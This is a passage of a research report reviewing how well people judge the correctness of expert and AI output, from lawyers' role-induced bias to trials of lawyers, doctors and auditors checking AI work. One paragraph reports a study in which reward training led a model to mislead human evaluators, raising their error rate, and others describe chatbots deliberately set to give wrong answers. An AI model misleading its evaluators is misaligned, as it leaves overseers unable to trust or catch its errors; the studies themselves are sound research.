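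Marijke Malsch's 1990 study of Dutch criminal lawyers is more encouraging. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues report that the more confident lawyers won more often, and that specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners. Malsch measured specialization by the number of cases a lawyer handled each year in a particular field. Older lawyers also did better, though years in practice made no difference. Dutch lawyers may have less need to sound certain of winning because judges lead the inquiry in the country's inquisitorial system.

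### What being given a side does

Lawyers choose their clients and their areas of practice, so a plaintiff's lawyer who overrates plaintiffs' chances may have done so before taking the case. Researchers can rule this out by assigning sides at random in an experiment.

*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) studied 391 students in business law classes at two leading US law schools. The students worked in groups of three on a real insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. One argued for the government, one argued for the defendant and one acted as the judge. Afterwards they predicted who would win. Half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who argued for the defendant and 40% of the judges. On average, the students were a little over 70% certain of their predictions.

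The bias can be detected without knowing the right answer, because both sides had the same case materials and were randomly assigned which side to argue. If their predictions differ systematically, at least one side must be wrong.

In most of the classes, the students learned their side at most about 40 minutes before making their predictions. In one class they had known for five days, and the gap was about the same. Spamann also reminded some students, just before they answered, that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference well within what chance could produce. A 30-point gap could arise if the assigned side changed the predictions of three students in ten and didn't affect the other seven, so it doesn't show that everyone was biased.

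Longer involvement doesn't seem to remove the bias. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, surveyed students at four US law schools after moot court competitions for which the median student had worked more than 30 hours. The students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had been assigned. The overconfident ones also tended to get lower marks for advocacy from their legal writing teachers, which casts some doubt on the idea that lawyers need to believe in their case to argue it well.

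Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, gave 149 students of various subjects a theft case and randomly assigned them to sketch a speech for the prosecution or the defence. The students then predicted how real German judges had decided the case, with €5 for a correct answer. Among those assigned to the prosecution, 64% predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of those assigned to the defence. A second experiment raised the prize to €100, paid to one participant in ten, and the gap was 16 points. Neither result is statistically strong on its own, but the gap did not disappear with the much larger prize.

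Beforehand, the students had rated similar evidence in harmless situations, such as a bystander who was 95% sure they had seen someone bring flowers for a colleague. After writing their speeches, the prosecutors rated the evidence of innocence 125 points lower than before on a 1,000-point scale, and the defenders rated the evidence of guilt 55 points lower. Neither group gave much extra weight to the evidence on its own side. These changes accounted for the effect of the assigned side on predictions, while differences in which evidence the students had looked up did not. In both experiments, the gap appeared among students who answered quickly but was not clear among those who took longer, though people who are less biased to begin with may take more time.

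### Doctors, financial auditors and weather forecasters

Doctors' confidence can be far from their accuracy even when they diagnose written cases, where they have no client to win for and can't influence the answer. In one online test, 118 US general internists diagnosed two easier and two harder cases, receiving the history, examination and test results in stages. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones. They rated their confidence, on a scale of 0 to 10, at 7.2 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder ones. If those ratings were probabilities, the doctors would be overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. The more confident they were, the fewer additional tests they requested.

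Some of that overconfidence comes from the choice of cases. People tend to be overconfident on tasks they get right less than about three-quarters of the time, and underconfident on easier ones. On a case that almost every doctor gets wrong, even a doctor with modest confidence will look overconfident. The test therefore can't show how overconfident doctors are with their usual patients. It is much better evidence that their confidence hardly changes with the difficulty of the case.

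Confidence also matched accuracy poorly in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, in which participants judged seven possible cases of oral cancer. Their average confidence was between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10 for every case, while the share who answered correctly ranged from 35% to 70%. They were slightly more confident about the case that 35% got right than about one that 54% got right.

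In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, medical residents' average confidence explained only 3% of the differences in their average accuracy. Knowing which residents were more confident would therefore have barely helped in choosing whom to trust, although each resident might still have been more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The residents wanted to consult further resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance.

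Financial auditors have a better record, though the evidence is limited. In 1982, Tomassini and colleagues asked practising auditors for probabilities about account balances and found that they were, if anything, underconfident. Auditors also tend to make such estimates in groups, so Lee, Bibelhauser and Chen (2022) tested teams in *Experts' Collective Judgments and Learning in Analytical Review*. The calibration of individual auditors may not predict that of a team.

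Tax specialists did poorly at predicting court decisions. In *How Will the Court Decide?*, Blaufus, Bob and colleagues (2016) asked tax advisers, tax officials and people with no tax training to predict the outcomes of five real cases from Germany's highest tax court. The professionals predicted an average of 2.39 correctly and the laypeople 2.49. Among the professionals, neither general tax expertise nor task-specific expertise made the predictions more accurate.

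Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service began giving the public a probability of rain nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed results from this kind of forecasting and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities, with rain falling about 70% of the time when they gave it a 70% chance.

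### How much feedback explains

The usual explanation is that weather forecasters get fast, clear and repeated feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow knows the answer a day later and then makes another forecast. Other people can also check the record. Bickel and Kim (2008), for example, scored rain forecasts up to nine days ahead against observed rainfall. A litigator may wait a year for a result that is open to interpretation, and the next case will be different.

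There is also a theoretical reason to expect feedback to matter. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, concluded that people whose beliefs are consistent should always expect their own probabilities to be well calibrated if they learn each result before making the next judgment. Without feedback, they should expect this only if they regard the events as independent.

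Suppose an AI tool writes twenty memos that all depend on its reading of one new statute, so the memos are either all right or all wrong. A lawyer who thinks there is an 80% chance that the reading is right reasonably marks each memo 80%. The lawyer will look badly calibrated either way, because the share that proves correct will be either 100% or 0%. If the lawyer learns the result of the first memo before marking the second, the other nineteen marks will all be close to 100% or close to 0%, and will match the results.

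Malsch's results fit the feedback explanation, because a lawyer who handles many similar cases a year has more comparable results to learn from. The explanation also fits the finding that experience did not help the American litigators, since twenty years of practice may include very few similar cases, and the lawyers misremembered their goals anyway.

Financial auditors are harder to classify because the quality of their feedback depends on the task. An auditor who misses a misstatement may never hear about it, but one who estimates an account balance can usually compare the estimate with the recorded figure soon afterwards. The 1982 result may therefore support the feedback explanation, but it does not show that auditors know how often they miss errors.

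Weather forecasters differ from litigators in more than feedback. As Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues point out, forecasters can't influence the weather, and they care less about the result than a lawyer does about winning. They also routinely state probabilities as part of their job, and by the 1980s the weather service was calculating its own statistical forecasts for many of the same events. Any of these could account for some of the difference in calibration. The students in Spamann's study were biased within an hour of learning their side, so a lack of feedback over a career can't fully explain lawyers' overconfidence.

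Feedback may also improve calibration without improving discrimination. If the German tax cases are typical, and professionals can't predict the court better than laypeople, a tax adviser who kept perfect records of outcomes would learn to say "about 50%" every time, which wouldn't tell clients which cases to bring. Feedback is probably a large part of the explanation, but separating its effect from other causes takes trials in which some members of a profession get feedback and others don't, not comparisons between professions.

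### From forecasting a case to checking a memo

Litigators predict an event that they want to happen and can help bring about, whereas a lawyer who checks an AI memo judges a finished text and can't affect whether its conclusion is correct. In that respect a reviewer is more like a weather forecaster, so the litigators' seven points of overconfidence, or the 16 or more in the top band, aren't an estimate for reviewers. Reviewers also can't forget a memo's conclusion as easily as the litigators forgot their goals, because the memo states it in writing.

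The feedback a reviewer gets is more like a litigator's, or worse, because a litigator's case eventually ends, while many memos are never tested. One AI tool's errors are also likely to be related, as in the example of the twenty memos, so a run of good results on one statute is weak evidence of how reliable the reviewer's marks will be on the next.

People with no stake in a case can also judge legal uncertainty poorly. In *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?*, Belitz, Engert and Michl asked 215 law students, who had no side to represent, how likely a court was to decide each of four cases a certain way. The students' estimates depended strongly on how they would have decided the cases themselves. Belitz and colleagues don't regard this as a bias, because someone with limited knowledge of how courts apply a rule can reasonably treat their own reading as evidence of how a judge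 will read it. But if reviewers do the same, two lawyers who read the law differently will give the same memo very different marks, and each mark will mostly reflect whether the lawyer agrees with the memo.

The doctors' results are probably more relevant to review than the litigators', because doctors, like reviewers, were judging something they couldn't change. If reviewers' confidence responds as little to difficulty as the doctors' did, the marks on hard memos will be the least reliable, and confident reviewers will look up fewer cases. However, the doctors had to produce a diagnosis themselves, whereas a reviewer starts with an answer and an argument for it. We need studies of specialists checking AI work to learn what difference that makes. A firm also can't solve the problem by asking its lawyers who knows the subject best, since Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*,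 report only a modest correlation between people's claims to expertise and their later performance.

Many reviewers do have a side, however. Suppose the client in the non-compete case is an employee who wants to join a competitor. The lawyer who reads the memo already represents that employee, and the memo's conclusion favors the employee. Engel and Glöckner's results suggest that the lawyer will tend to play down whatever counts against that conclusion. A firm could ask a colleague to check the memo without saying which side the client is on. It would have to do so before the colleague hears about the case, because Spamann reminded students to be neutral after they had argued their side, and the reminder made no measurable difference.

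## Experiments with general users rating AI answers

The explanation that comes with an AI's answer is often a reviewer's main evidence of whether the answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues ran the most direct test of how well people use that evidence. They recruited 301 adults online in the United States, showed each of them a language model's answers to 40 questions, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. These ratings measure confidence in the AI's output, which is also what a firm wants when it asks a lawyer how likely an AI-written memo is to be correct.

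### What people learn from an explanation

In the first experiments, 122 of the participants read the models' default explanations. Some saw exam questions in subjects such as physics and world history, answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For exam questions, this was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true."

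| Model and questions | Answers correct | Participants' AUC | Model's own AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 55% | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 50% | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 63% | 0.592 | 0.781 |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than participants' ratings did, which were only slightly better than guessing. So most of the usable information in the models about which answers were wrong did not reach the people reading the explanations.

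Some of the difference may come from how the researchers treated ties, which are probably more common in people's ratings than in a model's. But ties would have to make up about a third of all pairs to explain the whole difference, so they are unlikely to be the only cause.

Participants were also badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.29 in the GPT-3.5 experiments. On the exam questions, most of this error was overconfidence. The choice of questions increased it, because the researchers picked them to cover the whole range of the model's confidence, including many it would probably get wrong. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would have looked overconfident here even if their confidence suited the questions they normally ask.

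All three models are now well out of date, and there doesn't seem to be a direct replication with current ones. People would probably look better calibrated with better models, because more of the answers they rated highly would be correct. They wouldn't necessarily be better at spotting wrong answers, though, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

The models' own confidence isn't a very good guide to accuracy either. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and puts the average AUC at about 0.71. In a simulation at that AUC, cutting the share of wrong answers from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right ones. Showing readers a model's confidence would help them, but many confident errors would remain.

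### Length, wording and agreement

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations to find out what people were responding to. Another 179 participants saw answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated certainty ("I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The third length gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

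Participants were more confident when the model sounded surer and when it wrote more. The longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, and the statistical test favoured no difference. Both figures are lower than in the first experiments, perhaps because the researchers had assigned the statements of certainty without regard to how confident the model was, so participants who took "I am sure" seriously were often misled.

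To simulate a model whose wording always matches its internal confidence, the researchers reanalyzed the same ratings and kept only those where the two matched. For example, they kept a rating of an "I am not sure" answer only if the model's confidence had been low. In this subset, participants' calibration and discrimination both moved closer to the model's. No participant spent a session with a model that always worded its answers this way, however, and people who did might learn to rely on the wording more or might stop noticing it.

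Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the default explanations sounded surer than the models were because the models learned this style from human raters, who tend to prefer long, detailed answers. Another possibility is that once a model has selected an answer, it writes whatever text best fits that answer.

Some older evidence suggests that training a model on approval can make its errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model using a stand-in for human approval. Evaluators' error rate on the model's programs then rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and evaluators became more confident in wrong answers. The researchers also measured confidence in the AI's output, but they warn that the ratings aren't true probabilities because the bonus they paid wasn't a proper scoring rule.

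In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants judged AI answers supported by flawed chains of reasoning. Agreement with the answer was the best predictor of their trust, and those who agreed and trusted more also caught fewer errors. Agreement may have made them less careful, but missing a flaw may also have made them more likely to agree. Participants were poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because they thought the steps were too obvious to mention. The trust ratings are the study's closest measure of confidence in the AI's output. The experiment also recorded whether participants found the error, which measures how well they checked the answers but not how well they thought they had checked them.

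Missing steps are a familiar problem in legal work. A memo might conclude that a clause is unenforceable because it has no geographic limit, but omit that the state's courts sometimes narrow such clauses and enforce the rest. A reader who already expects the clause to fail may not notice the omission.

### Showing the AI's confidence

An AI tool could also display its confidence as a separate label. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested such labels with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants first chose an answer alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on exactly half of the puzzles.

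The researchers called a label "calibrated" if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and "miscalibrated" if it was the reverse. In this report's terms, the "calibrated" labels discriminate between right and wrong answers. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with "calibrated" labels and by 2 points after advice with "miscalibrated" ones.

People largely followed the confidence labels. When wrong advice was labeled high-confidence, more of the people who had started with the right answer gave it up, although most still kept it. Labeling right advice low-confidence had a much stronger effect. People who had started with the wrong answer kept it far more often than they accepted the correction. An AI that understates its confidence in correct answers can therefore do a lot of harm, because people reject those answers.

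Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues also found that participants rated the advice as slightly more useful when the label was accurate (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), and suggest that people may have sensed which labels were wrong. If they did, it had little effect on how they used the advice. The difference in usefulness ratings between high and low labels was much larger (2.48 against 1.87), so the AI's stated confidence affected ratings more than the label's accuracy did.

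Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions, because people don't take stated probabilities at face value. Exaggerating confidence could help when the AI is usually right and people are too reluctant to follow it, but it would worsen decisions about the wrong answers, which reviewers are there to catch.

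Participants in the puzzle experiment also rated their confidence in their own answer, from 1 to 4, before and after the advice. They were not asked how likely the AI was to be right, and the main results concern accuracy and reliance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that displayed confidence changes what people do, but weaker evidence about what probability they would give that the AI is right. In the income-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues, however, people's confidence in their own predictions did move towards the level the AI displayed.

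### Confidence in answers reached with AI

Many experiments ask people how sure they are of an answer they have just given with an AI's help. Their confidence in that answer is not independent of the AI. Someone who copies a chatbot's answer and says they are 80% sure of it is also, in effect, rating the chatbot's answer as 80% likely to be correct.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for US law schools. The problems require no knowledge of law. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem, and rated their confidence after each answer. They got an average of 13.0 right, compared with 9.5 in an earlier study of 3,543 people without AI, but thought they had got 16.5 right.

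In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants' confidence in individual answers was only slightly more informative than in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. It averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.62. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately, though the correlations were small. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues paid 452 people for judging their performance accurately and found the same pattern.

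Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that people judge themselves by the quality of what they produce with AI, which improves faster than their understanding. That may be true of essays or code, but the test-takers only chose between options. A simpler explanation is that they overrated ChatGPT. Asked afterwards how many problems it would have solved alone, they said 17.7, but the real figure was 13.7. They overestimated themselves by a similar amount, about three and a half problems. They also didn't question ChatGPT much. Most users rarely sent it more than one prompt per problem, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

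Two sets of experiments in 2026 drew press attention for showing that AI advice makes people more confident and less accurate. In the first, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting one on others. When participants used it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender." In an interview for Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw attributes it partly to the wording of AI answers, which sound confident and show few signs of doubt.

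In the second set, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). They chose the questions and the model so that the AI would nearly always be wrong. Participants could decline to answer, and in the one experiment that measured confidence, they did so 17% of the time without AI and 1% with it. One version of the task paid 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one.

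Both teams measured people's confidence in their own answers:

| Experiment | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, no AI | 65.3% | 45.8% | about 20 points |
| Shaw and Nave, AI wrong about half the time | 77.0% | about 51% | about 26 points |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, no AI | 29.6% | 28% | about 2 points |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, AI nearly always wrong | 75.9% | 10% | about 66 points |
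| Marcoccia and colleagues, no AI, with payment | 37.7% | 33% | about 5 points |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, AI nearly always wrong, with payment | 73.5% | 17% | about 57 points |

Shaw and Nave found that accuracy rose to 71% on questions where the chatbot was right and fell to 31.5% where it was wrong. Overall, accuracy rose by about five points and confidence by nearly twelve, which doesn't quite fit the press summary. The film questions did produce a large fall in accuracy, but the researchers had arranged for the advice to be wrong. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest question right, so the fall doesn't show what happens when people use a good model.

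The rise in confidence is more informative. Without AI, people answering the film questions knew how little they knew, and their average confidence almost matched their accuracy. With AI, they were about 76% confident. That would have been sensible for an AI that gets three-quarters of such questions right, and nothing told them that this one didn't. They seem to have been reporting how reliable they expect AI to be in general. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which asked about each answer separately, average confidence was about the same whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong. (It wasn't completely uninformative, since answers that people were surer of were still somewhat more likely to be right.)

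Money changed people's behavior more than their confidence. Marcoccia and colleagues found that payment led participants to ask for advice less often and get more questions right, but hardly changed their confidence with AI. When Shaw and Nave combined a bonus with immediate feedback on each answer, participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers instead of 20%, with no clear change in confidence. A firm that rewards its reviewers for accuracy might find that they check more carefully but still report the same confidence in their memos.

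AI help doesn't always make people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, and every group underestimated its score. The group that had only AI assistance guessed about half a question too low, and the group without AI almost one question too low, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence in individual answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in these two groups, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.75 respectively.

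The kind of help people receive may affect how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) had people make diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support. Participants who handed over only the judgment became overconfident in their performance, while those who also handed over remembering the information became underconfident. Unaided participants were the best calibrated. Perhaps people who do part of the work take credit for the result, while those who do almost none of it don't feel entitled to be sure.

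### Checking without the knowledge to check

Most of these participants couldn't have verified the answers even if they had tried. When Steyvers and colleagues let participants answer the exam questions after seeing the model's answer, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time and scored about the same as it did. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Even wording the model's answers to match its confidence didn't improve participants' own answers. They could tell that an answer was unreliable but didn't know the correct one. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers in it.

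The logic puzzles were nearly as hard. In a pilot test, people working alone got about 26% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing at random among the five options. On the film questions, anyone who hadn't seen the film or had forgotten the detail had nothing to compare the AI's answer with.

Shaw and Nave's questions are a partial exception, because people could work out the answers by thinking carefully. Participants without AI got almost half of them right. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers, so being able to check an answer seems to help people reject bad advice, at least on short puzzles. None of these researchers asked participants how likely they were to notice an error, which is the third kind of confidence a reviewer can have.

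People who can't judge the substance of an answer have to go by how long it is, how sure it sounds and how reliable they think AI is in general. A lawyer reading the non-compete memo also knows the statute and can look up the cases the memo cites. We can't learn from the experiments with general users how much weight the lawyer would still give to the memo's length and tone.

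## Studies of specialists checking AI work

Researchers have also run trials in which law students, doctors and financial auditors worked with AI output, but nearly all these trials measured only the quality of the final work. A few also collected ratings on a short scale, usually of participants' confidence in their own answers. There seems to be no published trial in which lawyers stated the probability that an AI system's legal conclusion was correct, so nobody yet knows whether the conclusions lawyers rate as 80% likely to be correct are right about 80% of the time. The trials do show how often specialists let AI errors through, which gives some idea of how confident they should be.

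### Law students with AI tools

In the largest trial of AI errors in legal work, 127 students used two AI tools from 2024 (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Powered Lawyering*). Vincent AI looks up legal sources before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation). OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it responds. Each student completed six tasks, such as writing a client email or a legal memo, with two tasks done using each tool and two without AI (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*).

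LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that students' finished assignments contained three hallucinations, or invented material, when they used Vincent AI and eleven when they used o1-preview. According to an earlier abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, work done with Vincent AI contained roughly as many hallucinations as work done without AI. If every student finished, each condition had about 254 assignments, so those done with o1-preview averaged about one hallucination per 23 assignments.

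These errors got past students who could have removed them, but the totals don't show how good the students were at checking. Eleven errors would remain if o1-preview invented 12 things and the students caught one (8%), or if it invented 110 and they caught 99 (90%). The published results cover quality, speed and errors, but not the students' confidence.

The trial also suggests that a partner who takes a memo's good writing as a sign of good legal analysis could gain more confidence than the improvement in accuracy justifies. Both tools made the students' work clearer, better organized and more professional on several tasks, but the evidence that they made it more accurate was mixed. The main exception was o1-preview on a task that involved analyzing a single document.

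*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an earlier trial using GPT-4, found large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality. It too measured the students' work but not their confidence in it. Schwarcz and three colleagues published another trial in April 2026, with about 100 students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Students used AI to synthesize legal materials, apply rules and revise their analysis. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that those who used AI early did better later, even without it, but that revising with AI carried risks. Revision was the task most like human review of AI work, except that the AI was helping to check the student's work.

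In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked some students how well they thought they had done. In 2022 they gave 206 students from nine US law schools three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, with factual questions about each. Some students also saw a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the text, or both. Every group answered between 85% and 88% of the questions correctly, and students with only the highlighting finished about 30% faster than those with no AI.

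In an exit survey, 68 of the students rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they had performed well. Those who gave higher ratings tended to have more right answers. That is encouraging, but the answers were in the complaint, so a student could usually tell when they had found one. A lawyer can seldom confirm that a memo is right by finding a sentence in a statute. The rating also covered the whole session and concerned the student's own work.

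These students also had no AI mistakes to catch, because Nielsen and colleagues used only summaries that two expert attorneys had both judged ready to publish. The attorneys had independently rated 100 summaries. Both passed 58, both rejected 9, and they disagreed about 33. They therefore agreed on 67, whereas two attorneys who each passed about three-quarters of the summaries at random would agree on about 62. They may have differed more about style than correctness, but their agreement was weak for one-sentence summaries.

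A small 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues used the same AI tool and came closer to real review. Two attorneys checked AI summaries for correctness and writing. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the summary cut their average time from 148 seconds to 83 and increased their trust in the summaries. Nielsen and colleagues point out that the attorneys could submit only acceptable work, so the study had no measure of quality. The faster checks may have been just as good, or the attorneys may have trusted the highlighting and missed more.

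### Doctors and financial auditors

Several teams have deliberately given doctors wrong AI advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed written cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital clinicians, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be a cause. Without AI, 73% of their diagnoses were correct. Predictions from a standard AI model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a model with a built-in bias lowered it by 11.3 points.

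Some of the clinicians also saw an explanation of the basis for the AI's prediction. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the biased model, and the difference between them and the clinicians who saw no explanation could be due to chance. The clinicians estimated the likelihood of disease, and the main results convert those estimates into right and wrong diagnoses. The results don't show how likely the clinicians thought the AI was to be right.

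In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. All could consult a language model's recommendations on six cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the recommendations. Those doctors scored an average of 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the other doctors. The scores do not measure the doctors' confidence.

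Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave GPT-4 to half of the 50 doctors in a trial. Those doctors scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors using only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have seen the right answer and rejected it, while others may have asked poor questions and never seen it. Asking the doctors how likely each AI answer was to be correct would have helped to separate these explanations, but the trial's main result was again the score.

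In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked professional radiologists for the probability that a patient had various conditions, with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions didn't always improve the radiologists' accuracy. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

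Those errors have a close parallel in law. If a lawyer and an AI tool both rely on the same leading case, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both could have misread the case in the same way. The experiment also shows that busy specialists can give numerical probabilities on realistic work. But the AI gave the radiologists a probability of disease, whereas someone reviewing a legal memo judges a definite conclusion.

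Research on financial auditors has focused on whether they use AI evidence enough. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's estimate of a figure in its accounts. Auditors who were told the evidence came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller corrections to the estimate than those told it came from a human specialist, especially when the company had based the estimate on relatively objective inputs.

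The size of a correction measures how much an auditor relies on the AI, which can differ from how confident they are in it. Suppose management values an asset at $10 million, the AI values it at $6 million, and the auditor proposes $9 million. The auditor has moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's value, but that doesn't mean they think the AI is 25% likely to be right. They may expect management to resist a larger correction, or believe that the true value lies between the two. The experiment therefore shows that auditors discount AI evidence, but not whether they discount it too much, which would depend on how often the AI and the human specialists are right.

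### Surveys and tests of legal AI tools

In a survey of more than 250 legal professionals by the recruitment firm Paragon Legal, 67% said they had needed to override or correct AI output, according to Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds*. One in five placed high trust in AI-generated legal work, and 42% had little or no trust in it. These trust ratings are of AI in general, not of any particular output.

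The 67% is also hard to interpret without knowing how much output each person had checked. A lawyer who checks 100 outputs has about a 67% chance of finding at least one error if the tool errs 1.1% of the time and the lawyer misses nothing. For a lawyer who checks only ten, the error rate would have to be about 10% to give the same chance. If lawyers miss errors, as the doctors did, the tool's true error rate would be higher than these figures.

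John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 law students in India about their checking habits. Students who had come across invented citations several times rated how often they checked AI citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had never come across one. John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences make students check more. Students who check more could equally be finding more invented citations, and some of those who reported never seeing one may have used several without noticing. Just over half of the students said they only sometimes cross-checked AI output.

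The confidence scores in the same paper come from AI systems, which answered 60 questions on Indian contract law in early 2026. Meta AI got 19 wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 on all of them, so a student who checked only the answers it rated lower would have missed every mistake. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got seven wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 on four of them. The researchers had told the systems to answer like a supreme court judge and give a definite verdict, which may have made them sound more confident.

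Tests of legal research tools give reviewers a rough idea of how often to expect errors. Magesh and colleagues, in *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They ran their tests in May 2024, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, and counted misdescribed cases as well as invented ones. In July 2025 the testing company Vals AI found that specialist legal tools answered 78% to 81% of research questions correctly, while ChatGPT with web search got 80% and lawyers got 69%.

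These figures predate today's models, and because they measure different things, they don't show how much the tools improved in between. But the lawyers' 69% raises an awkward question about what a reviewer should do when they disagree with the AI. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the tool is right 80% of the time, the lawyer working alone is right 69% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are then right about 90% of the time when they agree, and the tool is right about 64% of the time when they disagree.

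A lawyer who gave every disputed memo a 10% chance of being correct because it contradicted their own view would therefore be badly overconfident in that view. The calculation changes if the lawyer reads the cited cases and finds a specific mistake, which is much stronger evidence against the memo than a difference of opinion. It also changes if the lawyer and the AI make the same mistakes, because their agreement is then weaker evidence that they are right.

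### The record of invented citations

The best-known evidence of failed checking comes from courts. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in cases where AI produced invented citations or other hallucinated material. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

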